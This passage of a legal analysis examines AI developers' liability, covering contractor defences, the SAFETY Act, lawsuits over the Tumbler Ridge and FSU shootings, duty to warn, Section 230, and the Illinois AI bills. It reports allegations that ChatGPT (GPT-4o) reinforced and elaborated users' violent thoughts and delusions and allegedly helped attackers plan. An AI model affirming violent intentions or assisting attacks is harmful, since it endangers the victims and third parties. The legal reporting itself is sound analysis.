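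*Certification* gives further protection and is open only to designated products. DHS reviews the product's design and safety, and the seller then gets a presumption that the government contractor defence applies, even if it sold the product to a private customer. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the seller can lose this presumption if it lied to DHS or committed wilful misconduct when supplying information. Congress thus gave a judge-made defence a role in statute and let a DHS review replace the specifications in a military contract.

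DHS had approved more than 1,000 technologies by the programme's fifteenth year, according to HSToday, and UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate* put the number for 2025 at 75. Most of the stadiums chosen to host the 2026 World Cup had protection. The approval totals do not include refusals or abandoned applications, so they are weak evidence of how strict the review is. Each approval covers a particular product or service and eventually expires. One approval listed in DHS's *Approved Technologies* is for bomb-detection teams of one handler and one dog, and runs from January 2025 to January 2030.

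### When the government agrees to pay

Some military work is so dangerous that no insurer will cover it fully. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets federal agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. A briefing paper from the law firm Hogan Lovells describes this indemnity as comprehensive but rarely granted. The contractor has to describe the risk and the insurance it can buy, and the agency head must decide that the indemnity is necessary.

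Indemnity is better for victims than immunity because they can still sue, and the government's promise makes it more likely that someone can pay them if they win. But taxpayers take on the risk, and a company that expects the government to pay has less financial reason to be careful. David Panzer, a lawyer for government contractors, said in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* that companies may want to negotiate for indemnity after *Hencely*.

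### Protecting a product or an industry

Each of these protections applies only after an official decides about something specific, such as a hatch design, a bomb detector or a contract with an unusual risk. PLCAA covers a licensed gun manufacturer's new rifle the day it goes on sale, without any such decision and without the manufacturer having to show that it needs immunity to sell it.

In *Removing Torts*, Grey (2025) argues that governments should presume against immunity. Before granting it, they should identify the public interest at stake, assess how likely successful lawsuits are to threaten the industry, and consider how immunity would affect accountability, deterrence and compensation. If some immunity is still justified, they should keep it as narrow as possible.

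Product review makes it easier to follow that advice, because an official can protect one useful product without protecting a carelessly made competing product. But review is slow, and Brennan's objection applies to it too. If reviewers lack the time or skill to find a defect, their approval removes a victim's claim without making anyone safer.

### Would a general-purpose model pass the *Boyle* test?

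Suppose the US Department of Defense buys access to a general-purpose model. The model gives an army mechanic the wrong instructions for servicing a missile, and the missile explodes and injures her. She cannot sue the government, so she sues the developer.

If the department bought the same AI model as everyone else, *Boyle* probably would not protect the developer. The purchase would be like ordering a helicopter by model number, because no official would have chosen the feature that failed. A contract that required only a certain score on maintenance questions would be closer to the air conditioner order.

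It would matter little that the developer had designed the model itself, because in *Boyle* the justices rejected a proposed rule that would have made the defence harder to use for contractors that took an active part in the design. A developer could therefore write detailed specifications and ask an official to approve them, but it is hard to see what they would contain. An officer can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but he could not work out what a model will say to a mechanic even from a complete printout of its weights.

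In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, lawyers at Baker Donelson, expect considerable litigation over this. They argue that each part of the test is harder for an AI system to meet. Specifications tend to describe what the system should do, not how to build it. Whether a system conforms to them is also a matter of probability. If the contract allows one wrong answer in a thousand, the developer can argue that the government accepted some errors, including the one that injured the mechanic. If the contract sets no error rate, the two sides will have to argue about whether a single wrong answer means the model failed to conform.

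Koesters and Lemons also point out that the contractor usually understands how an AI system fails better than its government customer does. This makes the duty to warn especially important, but the duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a developer that barely tests its model is likely to have less to disclose than one that tests thoroughly. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks therefore applies to this defence too.

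The Army's mixed-reality headset, a project worth up to $21.88 billion, raises similar problems, as *Has the law of products liability kept up* (Skubisz-Gonzalez, 2025) discusses. Government auditors found in 2022 that the Army planned to judge the headset by whether soldiers accepted it, but its product description included no measure of acceptance. Microsoft developed the hardware, and Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the contract in April 2025 and became responsible for the software. If the hardware and software fail together in the field, it may be unclear which company is to blame. An AI model built into another contractor's weapon would raise the same difficulty.

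Skubisz-Gonzalez asks whether judges should expand the defence to suit such contracts or limit it to conduct that the military specifically approved. Five months later, the ruling in *Hencely* was much closer to the narrow option. That makes it harder to argue that an AI developer should be immune simply because the military is its customer.

The *Boyle* defence would fit better if the military insisted on a particular behaviour. According to CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its software for mass surveillance or to power autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". If another developer explained the danger of removing a specific safeguard and then removed it on the Pentagon's written instructions, it would have a much stronger defence against anyone injured as a result, because an official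 had made that choice.

Even then, the protection would cover only what the government had approved, so it would not cover a lawsuit against the developer by the victims of a shooter who had used its public chatbot. The test also requires approval by the United States, so a sale to another country's defence ministry would not satisfy it.

### Reviewing a model that keeps changing

DHS already grants SAFETY Act protection to some AI products. *Omnilert's AI Gun Detection Receives SAFETY Act Designation* (2025) reports that DHS approved Omnilert's software, which scans camera footage for guns. ZeroEyes, which also sells gun-detection software, first held a designation for technology still undergoing testing and later received a full one. Its chief executive told Security Systems News, in *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation*, that the company had to show DHS several years of pressure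 testing.

Gun-detection software has one main use, so a tester can run footage with and without guns through it and count the guns it missed and the false alarms. A general-purpose model has too many uses for any comparable test to cover all of them.

The SAFETY Act as written would also be a poor fit for such a model. The Act protects technology deployed to prevent or respond to terrorism, so it would cover a detector that missed an attacker's rifle but not a chatbot that helped him plan the attack. Developers would struggle to show that they need protection to release their models, because they already release them without it.

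Congress could still borrow the Act's method for AI, but reviewers would have to decide what counts as the product. A hosted model's behaviour depends on its weights, the developer's instructions, the filters around it and the staff who handle flagged accounts. The developer can change any of these in an afternoon. Military buyers already face this problem. The National Law Review reports that contracting officers ask whether retraining or updating a model after the contract is awarded is ordinary maintenance or a change that goes beyond the contract.

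A five-year approval makes sense for a dog team, but a developer may replace its model several times in that period. If every change needed a new review, the developer might have to leave a known jailbreak open while it waited. But without any new reviews, it could weaken the safeguards that the approval was based on and still keep its protection. A workable rule would probably let the developer fix urgent problems immediately and require a new review when it adds major capabilities or removes safeguards.

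Reviewers could also approve the developer's procedures instead of each version of the model. There is some precedent for this. In February 2026 DHS approved a security guard service, and the approval covers how the company hires and vets its guards. DHS's *Block Designations* extend protection to companies in a named government programme, such as one for screening air cargo. For AI, reviewers might examine how a developer tests its models, watches for misuse and responds to warnings. But a developer can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model, and a cap on liability would then leave some of the victims' losses unpaid.

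Neither approach works well for open-weight models, because users can strip out the safeguards after the review.

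## Can an AI developer be sued today when a user commits violence?

People hurt by a chatbot user can sue the developer under ordinary state tort law, because Congress has not passed an equivalent of PLCAA for AI developers and the protections for military contractors would rarely help the company behind a public chatbot. It is much less clear whether they can win. As of early December 2026, no judge had decided whether the shooting victims suing OpenAI have valid claims.

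### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen others and shot herself.

The lawsuits focus on what OpenAI knew eight months before the shooting. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and the company closed it without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that employees who reviewed the conversations thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police, as McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

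OpenAI admits that it closed the account, that it did not alert the police and that the shooter opened a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The two sides disagree about who decided not to alert them. The September complaints allege that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public relations and policy work, or someone under him overrode the safety team, and that Altman approved. This is alleged "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane was not involved and that the investigators report to Kwon.

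An ordinary negligence claim does not depend on motive, though a jury would probably think worse of a company that was protecting its image. The families can win if a reasonable company that had read those conversations would have called the police, even if OpenAI's staff made an honest mistake.

The April suits also challenge the chatbot's design. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), a complaint filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured, alleges that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". OpenAI replied that it has zero tolerance for people using its tools to assist violence and has strengthened its safeguards.

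Attempts to settle out of court failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the 30 new suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued too, as Mall (2026) reported in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. The local school district also sued, and by November OpenAI faced 41 suits over the attack.

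OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. Weichel quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with little compensation. Both sides have facts in their favor, since the shooter lived in Canada but the negligence claim concerns OpenAI's decision, made in an American office, not to report her. A judge who keeps the cases in California may still have to apply Canadian law to some questions.

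On November 18 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot.

The most recent ruling is about evidence. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. She allowed narrow redactions, and the plaintiffs had asked her to hold back conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she described a central issue as how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. This does not mean she thinks the responses caused the attack. The release will let the public compare the plaintiffs'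 account with the conversations, most of which should come out on December 8. Until now, outsiders have relied mainly on *Mother Jones*, which used unnamed sources to report that the chatbot had encouraged the shooter's interest in weapons.

### The Florida cases

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused man allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. In May 2026 the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan the attack. A survivor filed another federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

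Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in one of these suits, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed that shooter's account.

Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing it was dangerous. The state wants a court to order the company to stop the conduct and to hold Altman personally liable.

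Gun litigation has used both theories. The Sandy Hook families relied on a general consumer protection law, and Chicago relied on public nuisance. Consumer protection law suits a state because a state that wants misleading advertising stopped should have to prove less about any single shooting than a bereaved family does. But much of Florida's evidence has little to do with violence. In its complaint, the state cites a study in which chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about the news, and it objects to advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. This may show that OpenAI exaggerated its product's reliability, but it is weak evidence that the product makes a violent person more dangerous.

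In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an injunction, a court order that would restrict OpenAI while the case continues (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The same article reports that Uthmeier had widened an earlier investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges. Those would be harder to prove than any of the civil claims, because a prosecutor has to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

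### Did OpenAI have to call the police?

The Tumbler Ridge families' negligence claim depends on the defendant having had a legal duty to protect the victims, but American courts rarely require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The families rely on an exception that California's Supreme Court created in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969 a student told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The university had objected that therapists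 cannot predict violence reliably and that patients need confidentiality. The court answered that confidentiality ends when the public is in danger.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

A judge today could still extend existing duties to a new relationship, as the *Tarasoff* judges did. The better objection to extending them to AI developers is that a developer's relationship with a user differs from a therapist's with a patient. A therapist is trained to assess patients and has usually met the one in question. A developer's reviewer may see only flagged excerpts from a stranger's account, and may not know whether the user is planning a crime, writing a novel or showing off.

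California has also limited the duty since 1976. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability for failing to warn to cases where the patient had made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A threat against a particular school would fall between a threat against a named woman and one against an unnamed child, so it matters whether the shooter mentioned the school in the conversations OpenAI reviewed.

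Judges deciding whether to create a duty also consider its consequences for everyone else. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 flagged accounts will belong to attackers. If the developer had to report every flag, it would send the police thousands of innocent people's private conversations. These numbers are invented, but any search for something very rare has the same problem. Human review reduces the number of false alarms, which is why the allegation that employees recommended calling the police matters much more than the automated flag.

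Privacy law probably would not have prevented a report. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, when it tried to keep the logs sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it allows but does not require a provider to tell the authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

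A company can also acquire a duty by taking on a protective task and doing it badly. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it notifies law enforcement when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others. To use this rule, victims would generally have to show that the company's monitoring increased the danger, or that someone took fewer precautions because they relied on it. Reliance would be difficult to show if nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew OpenAI was monitoring the shooter. If every monitoring programme created liability, developers could also decide to monitor less.

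The families would have a stronger claim in Case A, an invented example in which a man discusses attacking his former workplace. He says whom he blames and when the building is full, so the possible victims are easy to identify, and only weeks pass between the conversations and the attack. The families would still have to prove that a call to the police would probably have prevented the attack. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have to prove this across a gap of eight months. Their experts might argue that officers would have visited the home and removed any guns. OpenAI could answer that the police might have found no grounds to act, or that the shooter could have found other weapons later.

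### Is a chatbot a defective product?

A product liability claim avoids the argument about calling the police, because it concerns what the company supplied. California also lets injured bystanders bring these claims, so it does not matter that most of the victims had never used the shooter's account or bought anything from OpenAI.

The Gebala complaint concerns GPT-4o's design, alleging that the model went along with violent thoughts when it should have challenged them or directed the user to real-world help. California's risk-benefit test favours plaintiffs because once they show that the design was a proximate cause of the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI can easily show that ChatGPT is useful, but that would not be enough. The jury would compare GPT-4o with a feasible safer version, such as one that ended violent conversations, and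 consider what users would have lost with that version.

OpenAI's later improvements could give the plaintiffs some limited help. Federal evidence rules do not let plaintiffs use such improvements to prove that the earlier design was defective, but they can use them to show that a safer design was possible if OpenAI denies it.

A product liability claim over a chatbot can proceed only if the judge accepts that the chatbot is a product. The most important decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the developer Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025),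 a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped represent the family, called the decision historic. But Conway decided only that the claims could go forward, and other judges do not have to follow her. By April 2026 the case was in settlement talks, and a settlement would end it without a ruling from an appeals court.

Her distinction between an app and its ideas comes from older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopaedia to pick wild mushrooms to eat. The federal appeals court for California refused to treat the information in the book as a product. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The plaintiffs can respond that their complaint concerns the chatbot's general tendency to agree with its user, not any single statement. But that tendency harms people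 only through the statements. A claim about missing age checks or weak detection of banned users would be much easier to separate from what the chatbot said.

A failure-to-warn claim seems less promising when the victim is a stranger. Parents might act on a warning that a chatbot can reinforce violent thoughts, but a man already planning a murder is unlikely to heed it. The developer must also have known, or had reason to know, about the particular risk. Judge Richard Seeborg emphasised this in a suit over the death of a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of a related state-court suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but he refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful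 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his view that the risks known to the defendants may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users may therefore not prove that it knew its chatbot could encourage a shooter.

In case A, the design claim depends on the model's replies. If the model refused every request and urged the man to get help, little about its design could be called defective, even if the developer was careless in ignoring the flag. The claim is much stronger if the model helped him work out how to enter the building.

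### Aiding and abetting a shooting

The accusation of aiding and abetting is the most damaging to OpenAI's reputation and probably the hardest to prove. The main precedent is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies had helped Islamic State by letting it use their platforms to recruit and raise money.

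The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and their algorithms recommended its videos as they did any others. The family did not allege that the attacker had used the platforms to plan the shooting. The Court said the companies had at most failed to remove the group, and it found no general duty to cut off customers who use a communications service for illegal ends. It left open the possibility of liability when a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

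OpenAI also offers ChatGPT to the public on general terms. In 2025 the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers were accomplices of rogue dealers. But unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, ChatGPT composes a new answer for each user, so if it gave an attacker useful advice, the developer's own system produced that advice. This makes it easier to show that the developer gave the attacker substantial help.

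To hold a developer liable for assisting a user's violence, California requires that the developer actually knew of the specific wrong it was assisting. Employees do not normally read a model's answer before the user does, and courts have not treated a model's processing of a message as its developer's knowledge of a crime. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, employees did learn something about the shooter, but OpenAI then closed her account. Closing the account is hard to reconcile with helping her on purpose, even if a reasonable company would have done more.

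A third decision, *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), makes the plaintiffs' task harder. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers after repeated notices that their connections were being used to pirate music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March. It held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service designed for it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had restricted this kind of liability more than it needed to.

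*Cox* narrowed liability for supplying a general service, at least in copyright law. It resembles the chatbot cases more than *Taamneh* does in one important way, because Cox, the internet provider, had been warned about particular accounts. But it does not govern state negligence claims, which do not require intent. The services also differ, because an internet provider only carries its customers' data, while a chatbot replies to its users.

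In case A, the families would have to show that people at the company understood what the man was planning and deliberately kept helping him. Evidence that they ignored the flag because they were busy would support a negligence claim but do little to prove this one.

### The attacker's own choice

In all of these cases, OpenAI can argue that the shooter caused the deaths. One form of this defense is that the attack would have happened without ChatGPT. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. Under every theory, the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI's conduct made a difference. For the design claim, they have to prove the effect of the chatbot's answers, and for the failure-to-report claim, what the police would have done if OpenAI had alerted them.

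The other argument is that the shooter's crime breaks the chain of causation even if ChatGPT contributed. An AI developer is worse off here than the maker of a defective gun, because no statute like PLCAA makes the shooter's crime the sole proximate cause. It therefore matters whether the crime was foreseeable, and an account flagged for planning gun violence is good evidence that it was. OpenAI's position is stronger in the Florida State University case if, as it says, it had no way of knowing what the gunman planned.

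### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has protected internet companies from many lawsuits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can usually sue the author but not Facebook.

Section 230 is a poor fit for chatbot output. It protects a service from liability for other people's content, but it counts anyone who helps create or develop content as a provider of it. The wording of ChatGPT's answers comes from a model its developer trained, not from another user. The developer could still argue that the model only rearranges other people's text in response to the user's prompt. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would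 fall outside the protection, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

The claim that OpenAI should have called the police is different because it concerns messages the shooter wrote. Section 230 might still not protect the company. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman said the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find and rape women, and failed to warn her. The federal appeals court for California held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, since a warning would not have required the company to remove or edit anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn her.

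OpenAI has relied more on the First Amendment, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as books and video games. American courts have usually rejected lawsuits claiming that a film, song or game inspired a crime, partly because creators would otherwise have to censor anything that might influence an unstable person. Goldman doubts that lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech, and he worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

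In *Garcia*, Judge Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism is reasonable, because people have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and many use chatbots to get it. But she left the question open for a later stage. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October the widow suing over the Florida State University shooting told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

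OpenAI could still be liable if a court treated ChatGPT's output as speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a published manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed. The publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, so the court could treat it as having knowingly helped a killer. OpenAI would not agree to that, and its policies forbid violent uses. *Paladin* therefore shows that speech can lose its legal protection, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT's output would lose it.

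The speech defence also matters more for some claims than for others. In case A, it would be strongest against a claim that the model's tone encouraged the man, and weaker if the model gave him practical help with a specific crime. It would barely apply to a claim that the developer let him keep his account after a warning.

### Leaving a dangerous user with an account

That last claim resembles negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a gun shop liable for supplying a customer it should know is dangerous. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe made negligent entrustment the first claim in her *Complaint* (2026), which concerns a ChatGPT user who stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI restored the man's account, and that when she later reported him, the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors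 charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

If her account is true, OpenAI was in a similar position to the Missouri pawn shop whose manager took a call from a worried mother and sold her daughter a gun anyway. Both companies were dealing directly with the dangerous person and had received a warning naming that person. The gun manufacturers that Mexico sued were much further removed from the people committing violence because they sold mostly to distributors. A developer that hosts its model knows what each account is asking for, keeps a record and can stop serving that account without affecting anyone else.

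Entrustment would also help plaintiffs establish duty. They would be blaming the developer for continuing to supply a person it had reason to think was dangerous, and courts accept claims about an act more readily than claims about a failure to act. Plaintiffs also wouldn't have to prove that the developer wanted the attack to succeed, so *Taamneh* and the Mexico ruling are less of an obstacle.

But the rule developed around physical things such as cars and guns, and a court would have to extend it to an online service. A plaintiff would also have to prove what the developer knew. A report from a named victim or a recommendation from a trained reviewer should count for much more than an automated flag that nobody read.

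OpenAI closed the shooter's account, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would also need to show that the company should have recognised her when she came back. That might be easy if she used the same name or payment card, but harder if she used a new email address and gave no other sign of who she was.

Finally, the dangerous person has to cause the harm by using the thing supplied. This is obvious when a customer fires a gun he has just bought, but harder to show with a ChatGPT account. In case A, the families would need to show that, after the flag, the model helped the man plan the attack or strengthened his intention to carry it out. If he had already learned everything useful by then and used the model only for unrelated conversations afterwards, leaving his account open made no difference, and the families would have to go back to arguing that the developer should have called the police.

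## Should AI developers get a liability shield of their own?

Courts may take years to decide when a developer is liable under ordinary tort law for a user's violence. A legislature could settle part of that question immediately by passing a liability shield. In 2026, Illinois considered Senate Bill 3444, which would have protected the companies that train the largest models from lawsuits over certain catastrophes.

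### The Illinois bill and PLCAA compared

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have exempted developers that published two safety documents from liability for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

| | PLCAA (2005) | Illinois SB 3444 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Licensed gun manufacturers, importers and dealers, ammunition businesses, and their trade associations | Developers of a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than $100 million of computing, to train |
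| Which harms | Any harm from criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, involving either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a model that commits what would be a crime with no meaningful human intervention |
| Fault that removes protection | No general level; the claim has to fit an exception | Intent or recklessness |
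| Conditions | A federal licence, but no safety standard | Publish a safety protocol and follow it before release; publish a transparency report at release |
| Exceptions | Six, including negligent entrustment and knowing violation of gun sales laws | None for particular kinds of claim |
| Reach | Federal and state courts nationwide | Illinois law only, until overlapping federal rules exist |

The computing threshold is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. PPC Land (2026), citing *Wired*, reported that it would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

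Most of the violence that a chatbot might assist falls outside the bill. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured about two dozen, far short of the bill's threshold of 100 victims. If a chatbot had helped plan the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a gunman killed 60 people and wounded more than 400, SB 3444 would still not have protected the chatbot's developer, because the gunman used rifles and fired them himself. The bill would also not have affected lawsuits by the families in case A, the invented workplace attack.

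For the attacks it does cover, the threshold has the strange result that a developer can owe more for a smaller attack. Suppose a developer carelessly lets its model help someone make a nerve agent. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and does little damage to property, the victims can sue for negligence, but if it kills or seriously injures 100, none of them can.

The bill formally requires more of a company than PLCAA does. The safety protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would lead it to act, how it protects unreleased weights and whether it uses outside testers. But the developer writes the protocol, chooses the thresholds and may redact trade secrets, and the bill provides for no inspection. The developer also only needs to have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring for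 weapons requests a week after launch could still claim protection, unless a court found that reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency test its models. Agency testing would at least involve an outsider, but the bill does not require developers to choose that option.

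SB 3444's fault standard resembles the one in the amendment that Senator Levin failed to get into PLCAA, although his amendment would also have preserved suits over gross negligence. PLCAA is more generous to victims in that it allows negligent entrustment claims against dealers. Under SB 3444, if an AI developer carelessly kept serving a customer who asked about nerve agents, the victims of a large attack would have to prove recklessness.

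### From SB 3444 to SB 315

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, testified in its favour, according to PPC Land, calling for federal regulation and warning against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". That argument supports uniform safety rules better than it supports immunity, since a company can follow one national testing standard and still owe damages when its carelessness injures people.

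Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). He exaggerated, because developers would still have been liable if they were reckless or if their model caused a smaller disaster. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

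In April the sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, told *Politico* it was "highly unlikely" that the final version of the bill would include sweeping liability relief. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that opposed the bill, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence of what people thought of the bill itself, because an advocacy group ran it and the question left out the bill's conditions, but politicians would have noticed the result. OpenAI later withdrew its support. According to the bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate kept extending the committee's deadline and on May 22 sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where it had started in February.

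Illinois instead passed a different law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. They must publish safety frameworks, pay for yearly independent audits and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the danger is imminent. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its provisions start a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026) emphasises.

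SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue and does not change their existing claims. It may help them indirectly, because an audit that criticised a developer's monitoring would be useful evidence in a negligence case. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two new California laws that also turn to outside reviewers. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

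### Proposals in Congress

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would create a true but narrow safe harbour. It would protect a developer when its model makes a mistake while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish the model's known limits and the main instructions that govern its behaviour, and it would still be liable for recklessness. The premise is that a trained professional who knows where a tool fails can check its work. No professional checks the model's work when a man plans an attack alone, so the Act would not help OpenAI in the shooting cases.

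Other members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. The *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, has separate rules for developers and for deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. A deployer could be liable for modifying or misusing the system without permission, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

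The AI LEAD Act would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product, a question Judge Conway only partly answered in *Garcia*. It also treats state law very differently than PLCAA does. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give people stronger protection.

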